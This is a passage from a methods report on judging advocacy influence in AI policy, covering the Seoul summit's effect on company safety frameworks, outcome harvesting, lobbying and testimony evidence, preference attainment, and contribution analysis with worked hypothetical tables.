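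It is harder to say how many of the eight published because of Seoul. The timing supports the summit as an explanation, since METR (2025) already counted 12 frameworks in March 2025, a month after the deadline. California didn't require frameworks until that September, so SB 53 can't directly explain the eight, although companies may have expected regulation.

Companies that never signed the Seoul promise are a weak comparison group. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), which grades nine developers, found no published framework at Alibaba Cloud or DeepSeek, neither of which had signed. But two companies are too few to prove much, and a company that already planned to publish a framework had less reason to refuse to sign. Magic, for example, wrote its policy before it signed.

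A company's general willingness to keep promises is a serious rival explanation. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025) scored 16 companies on pledges they made to the American government from July 2023 onwards. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association, averaged 74.4 per cent, and the other ten averaged 40.7 per cent. All six members (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) have published frameworks, but only four of the other ten original Seoul signatories have. Perhaps large companies with compliance staff would have published anyway. But the forum issued guidance on writing such frameworks and described them as central to the Seoul commitments, so Seoul may have had its effect partly through the forum.

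The case that Seoul made a difference is probably strongest for G42, Naver and xAI. They published after signing, and they had made no White House pledge that could explain publication instead.

Companies also influenced the summit. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) dates the first frontier AI safety policy to September 2023 and traces the idea to METR. According to *From Turing to Tomorrow*, the Seoul commitments drew on the frameworks that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind already had. The summit probably contributed by spreading a practice that a non-profit and three companies had begun. If METR's account of the idea's origin is right, METR can also claim an earlier contribution.

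Publishing a framework was easier than committing to halt development or deployment, the strongest part of the Seoul promise. In METR's comparison of the 12 frameworks in December 2025, nine set out capability thresholds, nine had conditions for halting deployment and eight had conditions for halting development. Only six had both kinds of halting condition: those of Anthropic, G42, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. By July 2026, the Future of Life Institute judged that four of these six companies had weakened or voided their pledges to pause, some by making a pause depend on what competitors do. Its index does not grade the other two, G42 and Microsoft.

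The Future of Life Institute campaigns for stricter AI rules, and its grading panel includes the founder of another advocacy group, so an evaluator should check its judgment against the company policies themselves. METR's *Published company policies* includes every version of Anthropic's policy since September 2023. In its index, the institute objects to version 3.0, from February 2026, which anyone can compare with the previous version.

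It is harder to tell whether companies follow their frameworks. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, graded the 12 documents on 65 criteria and gave low scores. They found many commitments too vague for an outsider to tell whether a company had kept them. A harvest can therefore record that a company deleted a sentence from its framework, but often cannot establish whether the company broke a commitment.

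### Where a harvest goes wrong

Wilson-Grau and Britt acknowledge that a harvest captures only the outcomes its informants know about, and those informants are usually the people seeking credit. *About OH*, a page by Outcome Harvesting practitioners, describes them as people who know the achievements and "are motivated to share what they know". That motivation also makes their accounts selective. An official who helped run Bletchley will remember the institute and the scientific report, but may forget the test access that never came. Evaluators can correct for this by drafting from documents before interviewing anyone, then including people who remember different things: staff at the signatories that published nothing, and groups that opposed the summits or received no invitation.

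Substantiators can be too friendly. Wilson-Grau and Britt let the claimant recommend them. The British press release on the Seoul commitments quotes 22 people from outside the two host governments, all of whom welcome the agreement. Many of them work for the signatories. The others include Beth Barnes, the founder of METR, and Yoshua Bengio, who led the scientific report that came out of the Bletchley summit. Bengio did add that regulation would have to follow. An evaluator who sent the Seoul statement to these people would get plenty of agreement but learn little from it.

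METR's several roles show why an evaluator should ask what each source is independent of. METR proposed the idea of such frameworks, praised the commitments and now keeps the list of which companies have complied. The list is good evidence of what companies published, because readers can open the documents, but METR is an interested party on the question of why the companies published them.

For the claims that matter most, the evaluator should choose the substantiators and include opponents, as with any other interviewees. On the sample form in the guide, the substantiator reads the finished statement and ticks "fully agree", "partially agree" or "disagree", once for the outcome and once for the contribution. It would be better to ask, before showing the statement, why the company published its framework when it did. If nobody mentions Seoul until the evaluator does, that is worth recording,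 and so are refusals to answer.

Negative outcomes tend to go unreported, as Wilson-Grau and Britt also admit. They suggest warning informants that a purely positive list will look either false or timid. The warning may help, but it also encourages people to admit something harmless. The list of promises is a better safeguard because it includes the broken ones whether or not anyone wants to discuss them.

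The method's most serious weakness is that it has no built-in test of rival explanations. Wilson-Grau and Britt ask evaluators to establish contribution "beyond a reasonable doubt", but elsewhere they accept a plausible relationship between the activity and the change. BCcampus' *Outcome Harvesting*, a chapter in an evaluation textbook, goes further and describes the method as not intended to assess causality.

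The guide's own model statement credits a coalition with helping to revive a Palestinian employment fund in 2009, after a research report, talks with ministers and a mobilisation of 1.2 million people. The labour ministry had resisted at first, and the statement leaves out why the ministry changed its mind and who else wanted the fund.

An evaluator can partly fix this by adding to every statement the main rival explanation and the evidence that would distinguish it from the claimed one. For Microsoft, a plan from early 2024 to publish a safety framework would count against Seoul's influence, while an internal message from that summer asking staff to write one before the Paris deadline would support it. Process tracing offers formal rules for weighing such evidence, but even weighing it informally would keep evaluators from accepting a statement merely because it sounds reasonable.

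With these repairs, a harvest could give a funder a reliable record of who did what after each summit, and show which claims of credit hold up when outsiders question them. It could support the conclusion that Seoul's deadline helped produce some of the frameworks. Evaluators still could not tell how many of the eight would exist without Seoul, because no comparable group of AI developers went through 2024 without a summit. To judge Seoul's effect on any single company, they would need to find its drafts and internal messages, or someone who saw them.

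## Finding evidence of influence in texts, lobbying records and interviews

Evaluators often can't get the evidence that would settle a claim of influence, such as a company's internal messages. The records they can get mostly document something narrower. A meeting register shows access (who got to talk to a decision-maker), a hearing transcript shows framing (how people describe an issue and which solutions they treat as realistic), and a consultation response states an organisation's preferences. None of these is enough to show influence, which *Measuring Interest Group Influence in the EU* (Dür, 2008) defines as an actor's ability to shape a decision in line with its preferences. An evaluator therefore has to connect what the actor wanted with what happened.

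### Successive drafts

An evaluator needs every dated version of the bill to find when a disputed clause first appeared. A group that sent its text after that date cannot have supplied the wording.

Software can then compare the clause with the texts that lobbyists sent in. One common measure counts the single-character changes needed to turn one text into the other, divides by the length of the longer text and subtracts the result from 1. Identical clauses score 1, and two 200-character clauses that are 20 changes apart score 0.9. *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026) used a cut-off of 0.85 to check whether a language model had extracted citations correctly. An evaluator could use a similar cut-off to decide which clauses to read closely, but the score is a poor guide to meaning. Replacing "shall" with "may" takes four changes, so a 200-character clause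 would still score 0.98 even though it no longer imposed a legal duty.

Text comparison also misses influence that leaves no matching wording. If a company persuades a committee to delete an audit requirement, the final bill contains nothing to match, so the evaluator has to look for a letter asking for the deletion and find out who else asked for it. Legislative lawyers may also rewrite an advocate's wording completely. Some influence comes before the first public draft. Dür imagines a researcher who sees an EU directive pass with hardly any lobbying and concludes that interest groups were ineffective, when they had shaped the text before the European Commission approved it.

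An advocacy group that sees a leaked amendment can post the same wording on its website as a "model clause" and later cite the similarity as evidence of its influence. A sent email or an archived copy of the web page is therefore better evidence of timing than the date printed on a document.

### Consultation responses

When a government consults on a proposal, organisations put their positions in writing, often in answer to the same questions. Political scientists used responses to the European Commission's 2020 consultation on AI, held before the Commission proposed the AI Act. They started with 1,216 responses and kept 505, after removing 460 that didn't identify the respondent and those from private citizens and organisations outside the EU. For each organisation, they averaged the answers to six questions about the risks of AI and six about the importance of mandatory requirements, all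 on a scale from 1 to 5.

Businesses scored 3.92 on concern about AI, compared with 4.60 for non-governmental organisations. The scores on mandatory requirements were 4.18 and 4.72. Businesses therefore wanted laxer rules, though they still rated the requirements as important. These scores measure stated preferences and don't show whether either group got what it wanted. Because most answers were near the top of the scale, the scores also barely separate organisations that wanted strict rules from those that wanted very strict ones. A company could also rate human oversight "very important" and then oppose the clause that would require it, without losing anything by giving that answer.

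Tran and colleagues collected 13,698 comments that American federal agencies received on 40 AI-related proposals and requests for information. They discarded short comments, duplicates and unreadable files, which left 2,664, and used a language model to extract the citations. In a test against comments that the researchers had coded by hand, the model found between 81 and 90 per cent of the citations, depending on their type.

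In these comments, universities, government bodies, civil society groups and trade associations each cited 1.7 to 2.4 times as many sources as businesses did, for comments of equal length. Universities cited research articles at about eight times the business rate. Tran and colleagues call civil society groups "honest brokers" because they cite many kinds of source. That label goes too far, because the study did not examine how commenters used their citations, and a group can cite many papers that all support its own view.

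The study measures the supply of evidence but not its influence, as its authors acknowledge, because many of the proposals had not led to any regulation. Even a citation by the agency would be weak evidence of influence. Tran and colleagues report that Alexander Love examined 854 federal rules and found that about two-thirds of the agencies' citations to public comments came with no change to the binding text. Love argues that agencies acknowledge comments partly to make their rules easier to defend in court. A group that finds its name in the explanation of a final rule should therefore check whether the rule itself changed.

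People can also easily submit many copies of the same comment. Tran and colleagues quote two nearly identical letters about AI and copyright, each from "an everyday American", one an artist and the other a small-business owner. They removed such duplicates because earlier research had found that mass comments have little measurable effect on final rules.

### Measuring who got closer to what they wanted

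An evaluator who has an organisation's position and two versions of a law can calculate preference attainment, which compares the organisation's stated position with the final decision. *Studying preference attainment using spatial models* argues that this approach has "monopolised" recent research on interest groups, with little discussion of its limits.

The calculation places everything on one scale. For whistleblower protection in the imagined state's bill, 0 could mean no protection and 10 could mean full protection for anyone who reports a safety risk, including contractors and suppliers. Suppose the first draft covers only employees and sits at 4, while the final text also covers contractors and sits at 7. An actor's score is:

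score = |position − first draft| − |position − final text|

A positive score means that the text moved towards the actor. Here are four actors, with what each of them really did:

| Actor | Position | Distance from first draft | Distance from final text | Score | What it did |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digital rights group | 9 | 5 | 2 | +3 | Supplied the clause on contractors |
| Journalists' association | 8 | 4 | 1 | +3 | Answered the consultation, then did nothing |
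| Company A | 2 | 2 | 5 | −3 | Blocked an amendment that would have moved the text to 9 |
| Company B | 4 | 0 | 3 | −3 | Persuaded the sponsor to weaken the bill before the first draft |

The journalists' association did nothing to change the text and was lucky that it moved. It scores as well as the digital rights group because the formula leaves out what each actor did. Every actor whose position is 7 or higher scores 3, the distance the text moved.

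The companies' scores are misleading in the other direction. Without Company A's lobbying, the final text would have been seven points from its position instead of five, so the company gained two points even though it lost. Company B lobbied before the measurement began. The first draft already matched its position, so the company could not have scored above zero.

The score also depends on the starting point. If the evaluator measures from the existing law, which has no protection and sits at 0, the digital rights group's score rises from 3 to 7. Actors can also raise their scores by misstating their positions. Measured from the original starting point, a group that would privately settle for 5 scores −1 if it says so, but 3 if it announces that it wants 8.

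An evaluator also has to decide how much two versions of a law differ. Dür describes a case study of an oil companies' forum that stopped a European compensation fund for oil pollution, which it had vehemently opposed. The researcher still judged the forum not particularly influential, because its influence concerned only technical questions. In AI policy, a technical definition can decide which companies a law covers, so an evaluator who gives definitions few points may miss the most valuable change in the bill.

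Text and timing can distinguish the digital rights group from the bystander. If the dated drafts support the group's claim about contractors, and the journalists' submission contains no similar wording, the evaluator has a reason to treat their equal scores differently. The strength of that reason depends on how likely the same evidence would be if the group had made no difference, which process tracing addresses directly.

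When a group gets what it wants without lobbying, the reason is sometimes influence rather than luck. Dür suggests that the European Commission probably anticipates how farm lobbies will react when it prepares agricultural reforms, so these groups may affect a proposal without lobbying on it. An AI company whose investment a government badly wants may have the same advantage. According to *Structural lobbying power?* (2026), researchers know little about how often groups get what they want without lobbying, because most studies look only at issues on which the groups lobbied.

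### Hearing testimony

Hearings show whom legislators chose to listen to in public and what those people told them. In *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI*, Leach (2026) studied 15 hours of testimony from the six hearings on AI oversight that a US Senate subcommittee held in 2023 and 2024. She coded the testimony statement by statement, grouping passages of a few lines into themes. Industry witnesses and senators repeatedly expressed three ideas: that AI will bring enormous benefits, that its development is inevitable, and that American AI companies advance American values.

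The witness list is evidence of access, but calculating industry's share of it takes judgment. Leach writes that industry representatives made up ten of sixteen participants, while her appendix lists 21 witnesses: eight labelled only as technology industry, three as industry and research, two as former industry, and the rest from outside industry. Industry's share could therefore be from 38 to 62 per cent, depending on which groups are counted. The higher figure includes former employees, who may have come to criticise the companies they left.

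Her findings on framing don't establish where senators got their ideas. Leach quotes a witness from the chipmaker Nvidia saying that the AI genie was out of the bottle, and then Senator Cory Booker using the same image, but Booker spoke at the first hearing and the Nvidia witness at the third. In another of her examples, the possible source did speak first. Sam Altman of OpenAI said at the first hearing that he hoped AI might one day help to cure cancer and address climate change, but that current systems couldn't do so. At the second, the subcommittee's chair, Richard Blumenthal, listed both among AI's productive uses without the caveat. He may have taken this from Altman, but such hopes were common in 2023. An evaluator would want a much more unusual phrase before inferring that one speaker had borrowed it from another.

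Committees invite witnesses who support what the members already plan to do. An advocate who testifies for a bill may therefore have been invited because the sponsor already agreed with them, rather than having persuaded the sponsor. Lobbyists can also give a friendly member questions to ask, which makes the exchange look more spontaneous than it is.

### Registers, released documents and the press

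Lobbying registers record money and access. *Influence of lobbying in EU policy process phases* (2025), a review of earlier research, describes both as objectively measurable because of the EU's Transparency Register. They are at least easier to measure than public support, although organisations declare their own spending. US federal lobbying reports list the bills a client lobbied on but don't divide the money between them.

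Lobbying registers don't show what people said or whether it mattered. Twenty meetings may mean that a company has close allies in a ministry, or that it has struggled to persuade anyone there. Companies can make their lobbying less visible by working through trade associations, while a consultancy may want a long list of meetings to impress clients. Registers are most useful for checking other evidence. If a group says it changed an official's mind in May, but the official's published diary shows no meeting with the group, the evaluator can ask about the discrepancy.

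Freedom-of-information requests can produce emails, meeting notes and attachments that the registers omit. Tran and colleagues used a request to obtain 146 comments that an agency had not published. But the US federal law covers agencies and not Congress, so an evaluator may get a company's messages to the Commerce Department but not its messages to a senator. Officials who expect requests can also telephone instead of writing. Campaigners may publish only the most embarrassing pages they obtain, so the evaluator should ask for the full release and the government's list of what it withheld.

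Journalists sometimes uncover contacts that are missing from official records. *Big AI's Regulatory Capture* (Birhane, Angius and colleagues, 2026) uses 100 news articles to study how AI companies bend regulation towards their own interests. It identifies 27 mechanisms, from lobbying to retaliation against whistleblowers, and finds 249 instances of them. The most common categories were attempts to shape public debate or knowledge, and evasion of the law. The most frequent justification in the articles was that regulation stifles innovation.

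Two researchers coded each article independently. They chose exactly the same mechanisms for 21 articles, some of the same ones for 44 and none of the same ones for 35, then settled their differences by discussion. This much disagreement suggests that another team could reach quite different totals.

The choice of articles mattered even more. Twenty-five came from a collection researchers had shared because the stories concerned regulation and industry influence. The other 75 were Reuters reports from around the AI summits and the final negotiations on the EU's AI Act. Lobbying appeared in 40 per cent of the researchers' collection but only 3 per cent of the Reuters sample. Neither figure measures how often AI companies lobby, because most lobbying never makes the news.

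Birhane and colleagues measured framing and tactics as journalists reported them, and they say they did not measure effects on regulation. Some of the tactics are not attempts to influence policy, because a company that ignores a copyright law has not necessarily changed it. The University of Edinburgh's *Study maps how ‘Big AI’ influences AI laws and oversight* presents the results more boldly, with a headline about influence and a comment linking the findings to companies' power over democratic processes. But according to the same comment, the researchers cannot draw a causal relationship between attempts at capture and citizens' loss of power.

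### What people say about influence

Someone who was present can explain why staff accepted one clause and rejected another, but informants with a stake in the outcome distort the account in different ways.

Advocates overclaim because members and funders want results. They may also sincerely believe their claims, since a campaigner remembers her own meetings in detail and knows little about anyone else's, and Dür notes that people looking back tend to impose a story on unconnected events. Officials want to appear independent, so they have an incentive to understate advocates' influence, and a senator will rarely volunteer that a company wrote his amendment. But if Love is right about why agencies cite comments, officials may exaggerate how much they listened when they write formal documents.

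Lobbyists sometimes hide their success. A company that has quietly won an exemption may describe the law as a painful compromise, because boasting could alert its opponents or embarrass the official who helped. Dür lists avoiding counter-lobbying as one reason groups play down their influence. An evaluator who relies on public claims of credit will therefore overestimate the influence of organisations that need publicity and underestimate the influence of those that need discretion.

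Asking people how much influence their rivals have is of limited help. In research on European trade policy that Dür cites, non-governmental organisations said that business had great influence and that they had little, while business lobbyists complained of being weak compared with non-governmental organisations. Each side may have believed this, or may have exaggerated the other's power in order to provoke a backlash. AI companies and safety groups have the same motive to exaggerate when they describe each other as powerful and well funded. Outside experts have less to gain, but they may repeat the common belief that big companies get what they want.

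Political scientists compared three measures of influence: groups' ratings of their own influence, other people's ratings of it, and preference attainment, which is how closely policy outcomes match what a group wanted. The two kinds of rating agreed to some extent, but preference attainment appeared to measure something rather different. Agreement among all three is stronger evidence of influence than a good reputation alone, though a popular group on the winning side could score well on all three without having changed anything.

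Interview questions about events work better than questions about influence. A document might confirm the answer to "Who sent you this paragraph?", whereas "How important was the digital rights group?" is likely to get a polite answer. It also helps to interview people soon after the events. Coffman and Reed's *Unique Methods in Advocacy Evaluation* describes debriefs that the consultancy Innovation Network developed during the 2006 fight over American immigration reform. Campaigners had no time for interviews in the busiest weeks, so evaluators asked them shortly afterwards what had happened in private. Interviewing opponents at the same time would give the evaluator two fresh accounts to compare.

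### Bellwether interviews and policymaker ratings

Bellwether interviews test whether an issue has reached people in power, without asking who deserves credit. The evaluator talks to influential people who follow many policy issues, such as legislators, editors and business leaders. At least half should have no special connection to the issue. The interviewees know the general subject in advance, but not the specific policy.

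The interviewer first asks which three issues are at the top of the policy agenda. The interviewer names the policy only later, and then asks how familiar the person is with it, who supports and opposes it, and whether it is likely to pass within five years. If several people with no connection to the issue raise it unprompted, it has probably reached the agenda. If they also use the advocates' arguments, the advocates' message may have reached them.

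The Harvard Family Research Project developed the method for a campaign for universal preschool in California. Evaluators interviewed 40 bellwethers in 2005 and more than 70 in 2008, when they added 30 local figures. An evaluator comparing the two rounds should analyze the local interviews separately, because adding them could change the overall results even if no one's views had changed.

AI is in the news so much in 2026 that a legislator naming it as a top issue would be weak evidence of advocacy's influence. An unprompted mention of incident reporting or outside audits would be stronger evidence. Even then, Coffman and Reed's questions measure an issue's place on the agenda and how people frame it, not whether a safety group, a company or a newspaper put it there. If a well-known AI campaigner conducted the interview, the respondent would also guess the topic, which could bias the answers.

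Policymaker ratings draw on what advocates already know about individual legislators. At least three to five advocates rate each legislator's support for a policy from 1 (no sign of support) to 4 (leading on the issue). They also rate the legislator's influence on a four-point scale, using criteria such as seniority and committee posts, and give their confidence in the ratings from 1 to 3. Repeating the ratings every year shows whether support is growing, and among which legislators.

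The support scale's lowest score, 1, covers both opponents and legislators who have taken no position. If a campaign persuades a hostile committee chair to stay neutral, the chair's rating stays at 1, even though the change may save a contested bill. An evaluator could fix this by adding negative scores for opposition.

The more obvious problem is that advocates are grading the results of their own work. The confidence scale discourages guessing, but it won't stop a group from mistaking a friendly meeting for support. The evaluator can ask for evidence behind each high rating, have a lobbyist from the other side rate the same legislators, and later compare both sets of ratings with the votes. If the advocates rated a senator 4 and the senator then voted to gut the bill, the evaluator should trust their other ratings less.

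## Building a contribution story and testing it against rivals

Contribution analysis, John Mayne's six-step procedure, uses drafts, registers and interviews to build a "contribution story", an argued account of what a campaign added to a result. The story is rarely definitive proof, as Befani and Mayne acknowledge in *Process Tracing and Contribution Analysis*, but it should reduce readers' uncertainty.

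### The six steps

Suppose the foundation applies the procedure to the safety group that says it drafted the imagined state's AI law.

In step 1 the evaluator writes a short brief that sets out the causal question, which here is whether and how the group's drafting and committee work helped bring about the duty to report serious incidents. The brief also records who will use the answer and how confident they need to be. BetterEvaluation's *Contribution analysis* adds an early plausibility check, because a full analysis may not be worth the money if the campaign was too small to have made an important difference. Two staff members could easily have drafted a clause, but they are less likely to have influenced a governor who heard from AI companies every day. A weak brief has a vague question, such as whether the grant "had impact", and no plausibility check.

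In step 2, the evaluator writes a theory of change and lists the assumptions and risks behind each link. The link between the group's text and the sponsor's bill, for example, assumes that the sponsor trusted the group and had no text of his own. One risk is that his staff had already borrowed a draft from another state. The evaluator also notes which links people dispute, because those need stronger evidence. Dybdal, Nielsen and Lemire (2011), in *Contribution Analysis Applied*, warn that many such theories describe how people carry out a programme instead of how it is supposed to work. If the theory is only a work plan, such as "hold ten briefings and publish two reports", an evaluator could confirm every item without learning why any legislator would change a vote.

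In step 3 the evaluator gathers the existing evidence and sorts it by link. The file should cover results, assumptions and other influences. A file is weak if it has thirty documents showing that the group held briefings but none showing that anybody used them.

The evaluator then writes a first version of the story, marks each link as strong or weak, and records who disagrees with it. Ton (2024), in *CDI@10*, considers this fourth step the key to the design. He advises evaluators to focus on the links that a critical insider or a sceptical outsider is most likely to challenge, which he and Marina Apgar call "causal hotspots". For the safety group, emails and matching text support the link to the sponsor's bill, but only the group's own account connects its work to the governor's signature. A weak draft hides this gap by moving quickly from the matching text to the signing.

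In step 5, the evaluator gathers new evidence about the weak links, which might mean interviewing the governor's legal staff and the company that negotiated over the bill. Ten more interviews with the group's allies would add little because, as Befani and Mayne point out, people with a stake in a project tend to praise it whether or not it succeeded.

In step 6 the evaluator revises the story. If the governor's staff say he would have signed any AI bill the large companies could accept, the group can still claim to have influenced the text, but not the signature. If the evidence is still weak, the evaluator goes back to an earlier step. It is a bad sign if the final story matches the first draft exactly or leaves out a failed link without explanation.

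The challenge in the middle steps can force evaluators to revise their findings, as in a European case described in *Contribution Analysis* by TASO, a British centre for research on access to higher education. The European Commission had paid non-governmental organisations to run debates among citizens about the EU's future, and evaluators tested the theory behind the programmes in 21 case studies. Programme managers strongly challenged the draft, which was quite negative, and the evaluators had to find more evidence for several findings or reword them. They still concluded that the programmes had set off no debate beyond their own small audience and had not influenced public opinion. Readers of a report revised in this way have reason to ask whether each changed finding was given more evidence or only softer wording.

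### When a claim is credible

Mayne gave four conditions for inferring that an intervention contributed to a result:

1. The theory of change is plausible.
2. The intervention's activities took place as the theory describes.
3. Evidence confirms that the expected chain of results occurred and that the assumptions held.
4. The evaluator has accounted for other influences, either by showing that they made no significant contribution or by including them in the explanation.

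The second condition needs some adjustment for advocacy. A campaign that abandons its plan because a committee chair resigns may be doing its job well. The evaluator should check that the activities named in the claim took place, even if they weren't in the original plan.

A contribution story can meet the third condition even if the group's draft had no effect. The group sent a draft, the sponsor introduced a bill, and the governor signed it, all in the expected order, but the same events would have occurred if the sponsor had ignored the draft and used his own. The inference therefore depends heavily on the fourth condition. In 2011 Mayne listed the disproof of alternative explanations as a separate fifth condition, which makes it harder for an evaluator to mention a rival explanation without testing it.

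Dybdal and colleagues report that Mayne distinguishes three levels of contribution claim. A "minimalist" claim needs only a sound theory and evidence that the group delivered its outputs, such as a draft or a set of briefings. A claim of direct influence needs evidence that the group was instrumental in the immediate results, such as the sponsor's choice of text. A claim of indirect influence needs evidence for at least the key later parts of the causal chain, up to the law itself. A funder who reads that a grantee "contributed" should ask which of these claims the evidence supports.

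### The World Bank's guidance

By the 2020s, evaluators were using the name "contribution analysis" for different practices. In *Taking Stock of Contribution Analysis*, Nielsen and Lemire (2026) reviewed 53 publications and repeated another scholar's suspicion that some evaluations borrow the name without following the method. The World Bank's evaluation group found that its evaluators underused contribution analysis or used it inconsistently. In 2025 it held workshops with experienced practitioners, which led to *Quality Guidance for Contribution Analysis in Practice*.

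Its most useful advice is to explain first how the change happened and only then how the intervention contributed to it, as the World Bank recommends in *What does quality contribution analysis look like in practice*, a post about the guidance. For the AI law, the evaluator would start from the public record of what prompted the bill, when votes shifted, and what the governor said he wanted. Someone who starts from the safety group's diary will tend to see each of these events as a response to the group.

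The World Bank also wants evaluators to keep moving between theory, evidence and alternative explanations, so that the initial theory of change gradually becomes an explanation of what happened. This is sensible, but if an interview leads the evaluator to rewrite a link in the theory, the evaluator needs new evidence to test the rewritten link and can't count the same interview as a test.

The post also recommends seeking diverse perspectives at every step, especially from people involved in the intervention or affected by it. In advocacy, they have to include those of the campaign's opponents.

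### Eliminating the other suspects

Contribution analysis requires an evaluator to account for rival explanations but doesn't prescribe a way to find them. The philosopher and evaluator Michael Scriven developed one, the General Elimination Method. TASO's *General Elimination Methodology* compares the evaluator to a detective. The evaluator lists the possible causes, works out the modus operandi of each (the pattern of traces it would have left), and keeps only the causes whose full pattern is present.

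For the duty to report serious incidents within 72 hours, the investigation might look like this:

| Possible cause | Traces to expect | What the evaluator finds |
|---|---|---|
| The safety group supplied the text | An email before the bill's introduction, and unusual wording in common | Both, including the 72-hour deadline |
| The sponsor copied another state's law | An earlier law with similar wording | An earlier law, but with a 15-day deadline and different wording |
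| A company accepted reporting in return for the removal of audits | An offer before the committee vote, then a version without audits | Both |
| The parents' network demanded reporting | Calls before the vote that mention reporting | Calls about children's use of chatbots |

Two compatible causes remain. The group wrote the duty, and the company's bargain helped keep it in the bill. The evaluator can include both in the contribution story.

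The rule about complete patterns is risky when some actors hide their work. If a company made its offer by telephone, there would be no letter, and a strict evaluator would eliminate the offer as a cause. The cause should stay unresolved unless the evaluator has searched thoroughly for the missing trace. The method also can't eliminate a cause that nobody listed, which is a good reason to ask opponents to add to the list.

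Ruling out rival explanations also leaves open whether something else would have produced the same outcome if the identified cause had been absent. Scriven (2008), in *A Summative Evaluation of RCT Methodology*, gives the example of a baseball outfielder who catches a ball that a teammate behind him would otherwise have caught.

### A campaign aimed at the Supreme Court

Michael Quinn Patton used Scriven's method to evaluate a campaign to influence a US Supreme Court decision. Several foundations had committed more than $2 million to a final nine-month push, and the Atlantic Philanthropies commissioned the evaluation to find out whether the money had made a discernible difference.

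The evaluators carried out a case study after the decision, which Patton recounts in *Advocacy Impact Evaluation* (2008). They interviewed 45 people, including the attorneys who had argued each side before the Court. They read hundreds of documents, among them legal briefs, the Court's opinions, media reports, scholarly work on the Court and confidential campaign files. They examined the litigation, the organising in selected states, the communications work and the coalition's coordination. They concluded that the campaign had "contributed significantly to the Court's decision".

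Patton considered two main rival explanations. One was that justices decide entirely on the law and their own prior dispositions, and the other was that outside influences other than the final push had mattered more. He writes that the preponderance of the evidence supported neither, but the article doesn't present that evidence, so readers can't judge how well he ruled them out.

Both rival explanations are harder to dismiss than this suggests. The campaign worked partly through legal briefs, so it could have influenced justices who decided purely on the law. A sharper version of the first rival would be that the same justices would have voted the same way without the campaign's briefs. Patton also recommends choosing the simplest adequate explanation, which for a justice's vote is often that justice's existing views. As for the second rival, Patton himself stresses the five years of groundwork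 before the case and the decades of earlier organising.

Evidence for the last link is also missing. The justices deliberate in private, and Patton admits that until they or their clerks talk, evaluators are "left to speculate" about what influenced them. The study may well have shown that the campaign was skilful and that its arguments reached the Court, but the published account can't support the stronger conclusion that the campaign "contributed significantly".

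The participants asked to keep the details private. They had kept the campaign quiet to avoid opposition, and they feared that publicity would expose their strategy, organisation and funding. Publicity might also have provoked opposition to the ruling or endangered related campaigns. The group agreed to circulate only paper copies among those who had run or funded the campaign, and to reconsider this each year. Patton wrote that in nearly 40 years he had never before seen people involved in a well-documented success who didn't want the story told.

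Their reasons for keeping the report secret were understandable, but the only people allowed to read it were those with the most reason to like it, so no one independent challenged its conclusion.

### The charge of confirmation

A campaign's theory of change is the campaigners' own explanation of how they succeed. If an evaluator starts from it, the steps of contribution analysis direct attention along that causal chain, and the evaluator can save the theory by revising it whenever a link fails. BetterEvaluation counts a theory as sufficiently developed partly because a range of key players agree with it, but a coalition can agree on an account that is wrong and flatters its members. Befani and Mayne concede that contribution analysis does not itself discuss the types and strength of evidence in detail. According to Nielsen and Lemire, Mayne vehemently rejected the criticism that the theories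 rest only on stakeholders' views, but a careless evaluator can still rely only on those views and call the result contribution analysis.

Naming rival explanations in advance is a partial remedy. Before the interviews, the evaluator can give the funder a dated list of the rivals and the traces each would leave, and later report on every one. The UK government's *Transparency in Government Evaluation Research* recommends similar openness about how evaluators plan and analyse their work. Sebastian Lemire and colleagues designed the Relevant Explanation Finder, a tool for examining rivals. Evaluators who tried it on a health programme in primary schools found it useful but wanted simpler criteria.

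A second safeguard is to ask outsiders to challenge the draft. BetterEvaluation describes an evaluation of forestry research in the Congo Basin that drew on 65 interviews and 130 documents. A steering group reviewed the working papers, several researchers reviewed the first case study, and another reviewer examined the credibility of the key findings and the evidence behind them. For an AI bill, the evaluator could pay a lobbyist who opposed it to write the most convincing account of how it passed that gives the claimant no role.

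The evaluator should also spend most of the remaining budget on the weakest link. Delahais and Toulemonde, who applied the method for five years, wrote that it was so demanding that they could not promise to analyze more than a few causal issues rigorously. For example, an afternoon interviewing the governor's counsel would be more useful than a third comparison of the safety group's draft with the bill, because the interview might overturn the report's conclusion.

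These safeguards largely answer the charge when evaluators use them, but the six steps don't require them. BetterEvaluation says that contribution analysis cannot establish how much of an outcome an intervention caused. Ton, Mayne and others have tried scores that rank the importance of different causes, but a funder still can't tell from a high rank how much would have changed without the grant.

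A finding that advocacy contributed to a result can leave open how much it contributed, which matters when the sums are large. Patton and Sherwood, in *Creating Momentum*, found that about $60 million from the Atlantic Philanthropies between 2004 and 2016 was "a contributing factor" in the growing momentum against the American death penalty. Seven states abolished it between 2007 and 2015. The finding would be true whether the money was essential in all seven or only brought one repeal forward by a year. An evaluator can often do better by saying which part of the result would probably have been different, for example that without the group, the law would probably have had a 15-day reporting deadline. Funders can use a claim like that, and opponents can dispute it, even though it doesn't give a percentage.

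### A one-page template for a bill

The evaluator completes the first four rows before interviewing anyone.

| Part | What to write |
|---|---|
| Question | The clause or decision, the claimed contribution, and who will use the answer |
| How the change happened | Five dated events from the public record, without mentioning the claimant |
| Rivals | At least three other explanations, with the traces each should have left |
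| Challenger | An opponent or outsider who will attack the draft |
| Weakest link | The step most likely to fail, and the evidence that would settle it |
| Conclusion | Which links held, which rivals remain, and what would probably have been different |
| Revisions | Every change to the theory, with its date and reason |

A second table records the links. Here it contains the safety group's results:

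| Link | Assumption | Evidence for | Evidence against or missing | Finding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Draft to bill | The sponsor had no text of his own | Dated email, shared 72-hour deadline | None found in the sponsor's files | Strong |
| Bill to committee version | Members wanted to keep reporting | The duty survived two committees | The company's bargain also explains this | Partial |
| Committee version to signature | The group's work mattered to the governor | The group's own account | The governor's staff credit the companies' acceptance | Not supported |

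*Quality of Evidence Rubrics* (2023) offers eight criteria for rating individual items of evidence, designed for claims about a single case. Process tracing can also attach probabilities to the evidence. The same page would work for a company's claim to have removed the audits, or for competing claims about California's SB 1047 and SB 53. If several organisations claim credit for one bill, the evaluator should write one account of how the change happened and use it for all of them.

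## Who and what produced California's frontier AI law

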